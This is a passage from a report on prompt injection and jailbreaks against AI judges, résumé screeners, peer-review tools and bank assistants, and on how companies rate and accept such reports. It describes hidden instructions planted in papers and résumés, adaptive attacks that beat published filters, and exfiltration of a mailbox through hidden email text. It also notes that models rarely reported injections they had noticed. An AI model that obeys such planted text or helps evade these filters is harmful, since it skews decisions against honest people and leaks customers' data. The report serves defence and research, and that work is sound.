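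Other tests found much greater vulnerability. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 25.3% to 45.7% of the time, with 200 cases per model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites attacks that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time after researchers used optimisation to find the most effective text. Wanjura and colleagues tested newer models with simple, unoptimised text, so their result is reassuring about a student who copies a trick from the internet but much less so about a determined attacker.

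A judge model's robustness also depends on the employer's or examiner's own instructions. According to the same survey, changing only the prompt template can alter robustness by up to 40 percentage points. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found large differences between templates, and found that a commercial judging platform from Alibaba was vulnerable. An operator therefore has to test its own system, because another operator's results with the same model may not apply.

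Scanning only one part of a document is also not enough, because the position where attacks work best can differ between models. Attack text at the end of a paper had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, but *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that the end was the most effective position against Gemini 3 Flash.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries had put hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their papers. The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review* reports 17 such papers and describes white text, often in tiny type, that asked for praise or forbade criticism.

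*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 papers with hidden prompts by searching for typical phrases. Some contained a short demand for a positive review, and others a detailed framework for the reviewer to follow. The true number was probably higher, because the search could find only familiar wording and authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

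One defence of hiding prompts in manuscripts was that they served as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap needs only a harmless phrase that would reveal a machine-written review, and it works just as well if the review is negative.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded that month. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if the author intends it to obtain a favourable review from a model. The conference did not excuse authors because it had forbidden reviewers to use models, just as an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer must not take it.

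ICML found a handful of these prompts among the papers it had already accepted. It let the acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably arranged their travel, but it contacted the authors and reported them to its board and oversight committee. It did not report whether the hidden text had influenced any acceptance.

Tests suggest that instructions injected into a paper could influence reviews written by language models. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found clear effects on most models, although two with 70 billion parameters were hardly affected. Even without an attack, the models reviewed papers much more favourably than people did, so a conference that relied on them would have accepted too many papers.

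Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers in ways that a search for hidden instructions would not catch. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that small changes to a paper's text raised AI reviewers' scores in 71% to 92% of attempts. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers whose experiments had never taken place.

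### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Many organisations rely on a person to make the final decision. This helps only if that person forms their own judgement, and a later ICML operation suggests that some do not.

ICML hid an instruction in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference, directing any model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

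The trap caught 506 reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use models. They had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers that belonged to 398 of the reviewers.

In each of these cases, text hidden in a document passed through a model into an official review, and the person who signed the review did not remove it. The same could happen with an instruction to praise the paper, although a reviewer who missed these harmless phrases might still have noticed undeserved praise for a bad paper. The operation is also a poor guide to how many reviewers defer to a model, since it could catch only those who copied the model's text without much editing.

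The conference NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text in the first paper he reviewed and rejected the paper because he thought the authors were cheating. He changed his mind after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. The organisers tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who doesn't ask could reject an honest paper.

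In Wanjura and colleagues' trials, the three leading model families usually resisted injections but mentioned them only 1.4% of the time. An employer who relies on the model to report cheating will therefore miss most attempts.

Employers can make staff less likely to defer to the system by having them assess some applications before seeing its score. They can also record how often staff overrule it. A recruiter who has approved 500 recommendations in a row may not be reviewing them.

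### Limiting what an applicant can influence

One defence is to turn each application into fixed fields before judging it. A model reads the résumé and fills in a form, entering years of experience as a number from 0 to 60 and choosing the highest degree from a list. Ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit, and the judging model sees only the form, so an applicant can't pass it an instruction through the years-of-experience field.

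The applicant's text can still corrupt the form. Invisible text claiming extra work experience may turn five years into fifteen, and the judging model could not detect the change. Fixed fields work better in lending, because the lender can get many of them from someone other than the applicant. If the lender accepted credit scores only from the credit bureau, the false figure of 740 in the bank statement would have had no effect. A form also leaves out whatever its designer did not expect, such as an unusual career that suits the job well.

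A second defence compares the text a person can see with the text the machine reads. Zhang and colleagues built two versions. The cheaper one costs about $0.0001 per résumé. It looks for tiny or nearly invisible text and uses a model to judge whether the applicant hid it deliberately. The other costs about $0.0134 per résumé and gives a model both the page images and the extracted text, then asks what is missing from the images. An estimated 92.7% of the résumés it flags contain deliberately hidden text, compared with 86.1% for the cheaper version.

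General-purpose detectors did badly on the same kind of résumés. Two caught at most 7% of those with hidden text, because they look for commands and most of the hidden text was a list of skills. A third caught 87%, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged had no hidden text.

In Roelofs and colleagues' lending test, marking the applicant's text as untrusted raised the average success rate from 93.2% to 97.7%, with no false alarms in 400 runs on harmless applications. Reddy and Gujral suggested a similar measure for external text in Copilot. Taktile sells this kind of protection, so independent tests would be useful. Barach reports that marking stopped every attack on 104 documents, but the screener was a simulation programmed to treat marked text as data, so the result is weak evidence about real models.

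Other defences make the system harsher towards honest applicants. Mu and colleagues added a rule to reject anyone who tried to cheat, and trained models to recognise instructions that did not belong in the data. Together these measures cut the success rate of false job requirements from 80.9% to 41.1%. They also cut the share of honest candidates with a favourable label from 46.2% to 26.8%, so about two in five of those who would have passed no longer did. An employer that adopted both measures could harm far more honest applicants than the cheats would have displaced.

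A further check is to score each application twice, once in full and once without free text such as the personal statement. If the score drops from 90 to 60 without the free text, a person should find out why rather than the application being rejected automatically, since the cause may be an injected instruction or an excellent statement. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where a small change decides the outcome.

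Finally, operators can audit a random sample of decisions. If an attacker has influenced a share *p* of them, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of approvals are affected, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one affected case, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 299. The auditor also has to recognise the case, so the sample should include each original file with any hidden text made visible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar approach for grants, where the system converts each proposal to a standard form and records suspected injections as part of the evaluation.

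### Review and appeal

A right of appeal helps people whom the system has wrongly rejected, but it does little to expose successful cheats, who have no reason to complain. An operator that checks only disputed decisions will almost never look at the ones an attacker controlled, so audits have to include approvals.

Appeals also work less well for a ranking than for a loan. A borrower can argue that the lender used the wrong income, but an applicant who came eleventh because someone else cheated may have been scored correctly, and so have no error to cite. If the employer later discovers the cheating, it should rank the remaining applicants again and contact those who lost a place.

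People accused of cheating also need a way to appeal. If the cheaper detector's precision held across all 2,030 flagged résumés, about 280 of them would be wrongly flagged. Common causes of false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks left by file-conversion software, which an applicant could easily have in a résumé without knowing it. Whoever hears the appeal should see the original document and the text that caused the alarm, and be able to change the decision.

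### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act classifies systems for screening job applicants and scoring people's credit as high-risk. Their developers and users were due to face new duties from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new deadline as 2 December 2027.

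The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections include the requirements most relevant to decision subversion, which are risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. As of December 2026, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants in the EU therefore has almost another year before the Act requires these protections.

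In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, already apply to credit denials. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision, and that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders owe these reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

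The rule that lenders must give reasons for a denial helps with only some subverted decisions. If text planted by a third party caused the denial, the lender would have to discover the text before it could give the true reason. If a dishonest borrower is approved, the lender sends no notice of reasons and has no legal prompt to ask why its system approved the loan.

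## How severity is scored and which reports companies accept

Outside researchers often find attacks like these before a company's own staff do. The company responds more urgently to flaws it considers more severe. It pays the researcher only if the report qualifies under the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and many of these programmes exclude jailbreaks.

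### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for flaws in its AI systems, running from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical. Its security staff use the table as a guide to which reports to handle first, and they also consider how easy each flaw is to exploit. For prompt injection, the rating depends on the result and on whether the victim has to do anything:

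| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or take privileged actions as that user, with no action by the victim | Critical |
| The same, after one or more clicks by the victim | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Content-related issue |

By these criteria, SearchLeak would be Important, because the victim had to click a link. EchoLeak would be Critical, provided that asking Copilot an ordinary work question doesn't count as user interaction. The ratings would differ because EchoLeak succeeds more easily, even though both attacks could expose a victim's email.

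Microsoft gives the same ratings to input perturbation, which it also calls model evasion. An earlier Microsoft guide rated these attacks critical. Under the current table, getting a scam past an email filter counts only as a content-related issue unless the attacker can also steal data or act as another user.

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its responsible-AI principles. The label "content-related issue" is not a severity level, so the table does not distinguish an insulting summary from usable bomb-making instructions.

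The rating for attacks that extract information from a model depends mostly on how confidential the information is. Copying a confidential model is Critical, and reconstructing confidential training records is Important. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope, whatever the prompt contains.

### The missing rating for decisions

The table also covers poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training so that it misbehaves later. Poisoning is Critical if the model's decisions affect other users, and Low if they affect only the attacker.

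Suppose Microsoft ran a service that scored job applicants. One attacker plants false records in the training data so the model favours résumés containing a certain phrase. Another hides an instruction in a résumé and gets the same high score from an untampered model. Either attack may cause an honest applicant to lose an interview, but Microsoft would rate the first Critical and treat the second as a content-related issue with no severity rating.

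Poisoning deserves a higher severity rating because a poisoned model may misjudge applicants for months, while a hidden instruction changes one application's score. But the hidden instruction still deserves a rating, especially since thousands of applicants could copy an instruction that works.

When Microsoft introduced the ratings in 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, it assigned higher severity when a manipulated response went directly to other users or influenced decisions about them. The current table still applies that rule to poisoning but no longer to prompts. Microsoft may now leave manipulated decisions to its responsible-AI staff, which would match its 2024 lists.

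A manipulated decision could still get a security rating if the system acts on it. If the screening service sends job offers from a recruiter's account, an injection that triggers an offer arguably performs a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf, which is rated Critical. If the service only shows the recruiter a score, the same injection is a content-related issue, even if the recruiter follows every recommendation.

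### The suspension of Fable 5

The table is of little use for direct jailbreaks because it mainly covers harm to other users of the same system. In June 2026, a dispute over one such jailbreak took a leading model offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

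Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

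Nobody disputed that the jailbreak had worked, but people disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic argued that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic calls its early draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up should mean a jailbreak several times more serious. The level depends on four scores:

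- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
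- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

If G, B, E and D are the four scores in that order, the initial level is:

- CJS-0, if G = 0
- the level whose range contains G + B + E + D, if G > 0

Anthropic can then raise the level but not lower it. It might raise it if a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

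Adding the scores lets a high score on one measure offset a low one on another. A well-known jailbreak that helps attackers modestly may reach the same level as a secret one that helps them a great deal. That makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but it is not possible to tell from the level alone what an attacker could do. The score also rises when somebody publishes the technique, even though the model and the jailbreak stay the same.

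### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain also changes over time, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that a vast number of programs use to record events, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the flaw.

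If this happens in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, the attacker gains something unavailable elsewhere, so G is above zero and the other three scores count too. Anthropic would also have grounds to raise the final level because so many programs contained Log4j.

If the same jailbreak happens today, the model produces the same output, but G is zero because every vulnerability scanner can already detect Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works on the first attempt.

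By this reasoning, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably have scored zero or close to it, since weaker models could do the same work. This is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale during a dispute about that jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies whose models it rates also control it, and favors handing it to an industry body such as OWASP. But the principle predates the dispute. In 2023, Google excluded reports of harm "already possible with other tools" from its bug bounty.

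An attack can score zero for capability gain and still do harm. JADEPUFFER's agent, for example, got in through a known flaw. A jailbreak that only identifies such a flaw should get a low score, but one that lets an expert attack hundreds of neglected servers in a day should get a higher one. Scorers therefore have to consider how much the model speeds up the whole attack.

The baseline could also hide a gradual increase in danger. If several companies' models gained the same dangerous ability within a few months, each company could point to the others' models to justify a low score for a jailbreak of its own, even though attackers would be much more capable than a year earlier.

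A shared scale might not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic had to run other models on the same tasks before it could show that the capability gain was small, and reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon took about two weeks. With an agreed scale, the government would have known which tests to ask for, but it would still have had to decide what to do while waiting for the results.

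### Harms outside the scale

The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, including ransomware. It does not cover weapon instructions, hateful content or manipulated loan decisions. Anthropic also excludes fraud without malware and most cryptocurrency theft from the scope of its cyber classifiers.

The four scores are poorly suited to data theft through a victim's own assistant. An attack like EchoLeak gives the attacker the contents of a mailbox, not a new hacking ability, and none of the scores measures what the hijacked system can reach. Resilient Cyber also criticises this omission.

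Microsoft's table and Anthropic's scale therefore cover different harms. The table rates EchoLeak Critical, but EchoLeak has no obvious place on the scale. A jailbreak that produces new ransomware could score highly on the scale but has no severity rating in the table. Neither rates a hiring decision changed by hidden text.

Resilient Cyber points to a broader alternative, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers poisoning and misbehaving agents and had reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on any single score. For years, US government agencies used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to set deadlines for fixing them. But a CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system, so a federal directive replaced those deadlines with a method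 that takes more account of circumstances.

### What 264 companies accept

A company can rate only the flaws it knows about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. These policies tell outsiders how to report a flaw and which flaws the company will consider. Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

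The study's best-known figures are that companies accept prompt injection 71% of the time, harmful output 45% and jailbreaking 27%. These are shares of the policies' mentions of each flaw, not shares of the 264 companies, and the numbers behind them are small:

| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying the model | 10 | 9 | 90% |
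| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

If each mention comes from a different company, fewer than 4% of the 264 companies explicitly accept prompt injection reports and about 1% accept jailbreak reports. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 mentions, so it would have been 45% if two more companies had accepted them instead of excluding them.

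The real acceptance rate for prompt injection is probably higher than 4%, because a company may accept AI flaws under its general rules. Piao and colleagues classified 115 companies as silent on the subject. One of them, the coding tool maker Cursor, had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy did not mention AI.

Companies were most consistent when their policies described an attack's result, such as unauthorised access, instead of its technique. They accepted 29 of 32 such mentions (91%). Companies may therefore reject a report of "a jailbreak" but will probably consider one that shows the same technique gave access to another customer's data.

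Of the 33 programmes that paid for AI flaws and had public rewards, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Current rules at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The study covers policies up to August 2025, and all three companies have since changed their programmes.

Google began accepting AI reports in October 2023 through an existing programme for abuse of its products. It received more than 140 reports in the first year, and about one in six led to a fix (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI programme.

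SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's new programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a leading product such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data from such a product. Bonuses can bring a single reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

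SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. But Google defines its categories by the result of an attack, so an injection that leaks a victim's data should still qualify, though one that only produces bad content does not.

Reports of manipulated decisions have become harder to fit into an accepted category at Google, as they have at Microsoft. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied before the new programme, explicitly accepted injections into tools whose responses decide something that directly affects victims. SecurityWeek's list for the new programme has no such category. A researcher may now have to show that the manipulated decision changed a victim's account or data.

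OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that do not meet its criteria for a security flaw. OpenAI accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological threats. OpenAI may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

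The 50% rule spares staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google staff fail to reproduce an attack, they cannot tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works once in a hundred attempts. But the rule excludes some serious attacks. If an attacker sent 1,000 users an email containing a prompt injection that works only 10% of the time, it would still hijack about 100 agents.

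Anthropic limits its main bug bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks researchers to report them by email. In May 2026, the bounty replaced a disclosure programme that had also excluded content issues (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, more than Google's highest reward for taking over a victim's account. Anthropic gives participants a fixed set of harmful questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers they obtain are. Since July 2026, researchers have also been able to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

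| Report | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text that steals a user's data | Up to $15,000 before bonuses | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Main bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code |
| Jailbreak that produces offensive text | Report through the product | Out of scope | Report by email |
| Universal jailbreak for biological threats | Report through the product | Occasional private campaigns | Up to $35,000 for approved participants |

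Researchers in Anthropic's biological programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps dangerous techniques private but makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the safeguards work. Google, whose approach Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence", asks for time to fix a flaw before publication but does not otherwise control what researchers publish.

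These programmes cover the companies' own products. An applicant who finds that hidden text fools an employer's résumé screener would have to tell the employer or the company that sold the screener, and many AI companies have no channel for receiving such reports.

### Why companies exclude content reports

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from Google's programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

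The first reason is weak for dangerous instructions and malware, because their victims are outside the session. The third is much stronger. A bounty works well when each payment leads to a fix that permanently removes a flaw, but a company could pay for thousands of jailbreaks and still leave attackers with plenty more. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI has similarly argued that model safety issues are not separate flaws it can fix directly.

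Jailbreaks still deserve attention, and Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that they do real harm. A company can reduce all three problems by concentrating on a narrow subject, as Anthropic does in its biological programme. The programme's set questions make impact easier to measure, and paying only for universal techniques excludes most minor variations.

Piao and colleagues object more broadly that companies exclude the harms the public hears about most often. They examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content.

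This contrast is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the database depends on journalism and so probably misses security flaws that companies fixed quietly, and because many content incidents involve no attacker. Content is the largest concern in the sample, at 41%, but not a majority.

For these reasons, the study is better evidence for collecting content reports than for paying bounties on them. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track these problems through dedicated reporting channels and share the data with outside researchers. A company that rewarded only the first person to report a problem would pay for one of 500 complaints about the same dangerous medical answer and close the rest as duplicates, even though the number of complaints is the best sign of how many people the answer has reached.

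## Matching defences to classes of harm

A company that fixes every jailbreak it hears about will still face new ones, so it also needs to limit what a successful jailbreak can do. If severity depends on the consequence, as Microsoft argues, each class of harm may need its own defence. An invented bank offers a way to test this. Its AI assistant does three jobs:

- summarising loan officers' email and searching their mailboxes to answer their questions
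- answering customers in a chat window, where it can waive fees
- reading loan applications and recommending approval or refusal to a loan officer

### Filters for jailbreaks and injected instructions

The bank would probably start with a filter, because one filter can check emails, chat messages and loan applications. Unlike a safety classifier, it looks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions to the model inside a document.

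These filters can look excellent until attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, four of which were filters. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence.

The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, let the attacker learn. In each round, the attacker tried several wordings, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next set. The team had four ways of doing this:

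- calculating from the model's internal numbers which changes of wording would help
- training a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones
- having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts
- running a competition with more than 500 human participants

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
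|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording designed to block jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
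| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a test task | All |

In April 2024, Microsoft reported that spotlighting reduced the success rate of prompt injections from more than 20% to a level too low to detect.

Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled attackers. The rates cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the team tested each one on different tasks.

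Other tests support the same conclusion. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups meant to protect secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it succeeded, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the testers had planted these secrets, and code can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognise a customer's private information.

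### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Newer models resist injected instructions much better without any filter, but attackers can use newer models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. The researchers switched off the external filters on Google's Gemini models to see how well the models themselves resisted. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to get the target model to use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

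Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Three open-weight models withstood the full attack in only one scenario each. The attackers in these tests also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the tester's attacker was too weak.

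The attackers' goals were harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. This choice isolates whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, but models might have refused more often if the actions had looked dangerous. In a smaller test with Google's filters on, a weaker attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6.

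Developers have started to build such attackers themselves. OpenAI trained one because its latest models had saturated the usual tests, according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

How well an attacker can adapt to the bank's filter depends on the feedback they get. Nasr and colleagues' search attack received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which the bank would never reveal. A customer in the chat window sees only the reply, but it comes within seconds and they can try again. A loan applicant may wait days for a decision and learn little from it. Someone attacking a loan officer by email gets no feedback unless the stolen data arrives.

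The email attacker could practise on another system, but attacks that worked there might fail on the target. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but none worked on the closed models they tested. A bank that bought a popular assistant would be easier to attack than one that built its own, because the attacker could buy the same product and practise on it.

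### What a miss rate means

Suppose the bank's filter stops 99% of attacks, and an attacker sends a loan officer 500 differently worded emails. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On average, five get through. If the assistant obeys one of them and has a way to send data out, the attacker can copy the whole mailbox, including letters from perhaps 3,000 customers, so the other four add almost no further harm.

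Now suppose 500 loan applications contain hidden instructions. About five again get past the filter, but each affects only one loan. If the loans average $20,000 and the loan officer accepts every recommendation, the bank wrongly lends about $100,000.

A better filter also helps the two jobs differently. The table assumes that every attack the filter misses succeeds.

| Attacks the filter misses | Chance of losing the mailbox | Average number of manipulated loans |
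|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 0.05 |

Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 90% of the bad loans but reduces the risk to the mailbox by only 60%. To bring that risk below 1%, the filter could miss no more than about one attack in 50,000.

Weapon instructions and malware resemble the mailbox, because the attacker needs only one good answer and can copy it. Each wrongly waived fee, like each bad loan, costs the bank a limited amount. But the loss from loans grows quickly if an applicant publishes a trick that works and hundreds of others copy it, because the filter will probably miss the copies too.

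Real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding test. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If attempts had been independent, attackers would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so an attacker who had failed 50 times in one scenario was likely to keep failing.

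The calculation for the bank is therefore too pessimistic about 500 similar emails. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. If the attacker sends the same email to 500 employees, the average number that get through is still five, but the filter will probably either block every copy or let them all through, breaching every mailbox.

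A persistent attacker can often get past a good filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a coding test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Detectors for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios, an advantage real attackers usually lack, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

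### Five attacks on the bank

**Dangerous instructions.** A customer jailbreaks the chat to get instructions for making a weapon. The possible victims are members of the public, and the knowledge is in the model's weights, so access controls on customer records don't help. The bank can use the provider's safety classifier and restrict the chat to banking. Its filters should also check whole conversations, to catch gradual jailbreaks such as Crescendo. Microsoft found that giving its existing detectors the earlier conversation made Crescendo much less effective.

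**Malware.** Another customer uses the chat to develop ransomware and attack other companies. A bank's chat doesn't need to write programs, so restricting it to banking helps here too. Checking single messages does little, so the bank has to monitor each customer over time. The provider may not be able to do this if all the requests arrive through the bank's single account, and closing that account would cut off every honest customer.

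In one example of data exfiltration, a stranger sends a loan officer an email with hidden instructions that make the officer's AI assistant send out the contents of the mailbox. The victims are the loan officer and the customers who wrote to the bank. The most useful defence is software that controls where the assistant can send data. A filter for offensive answers would do little, because a list of customers' names and incomes contains nothing offensive.

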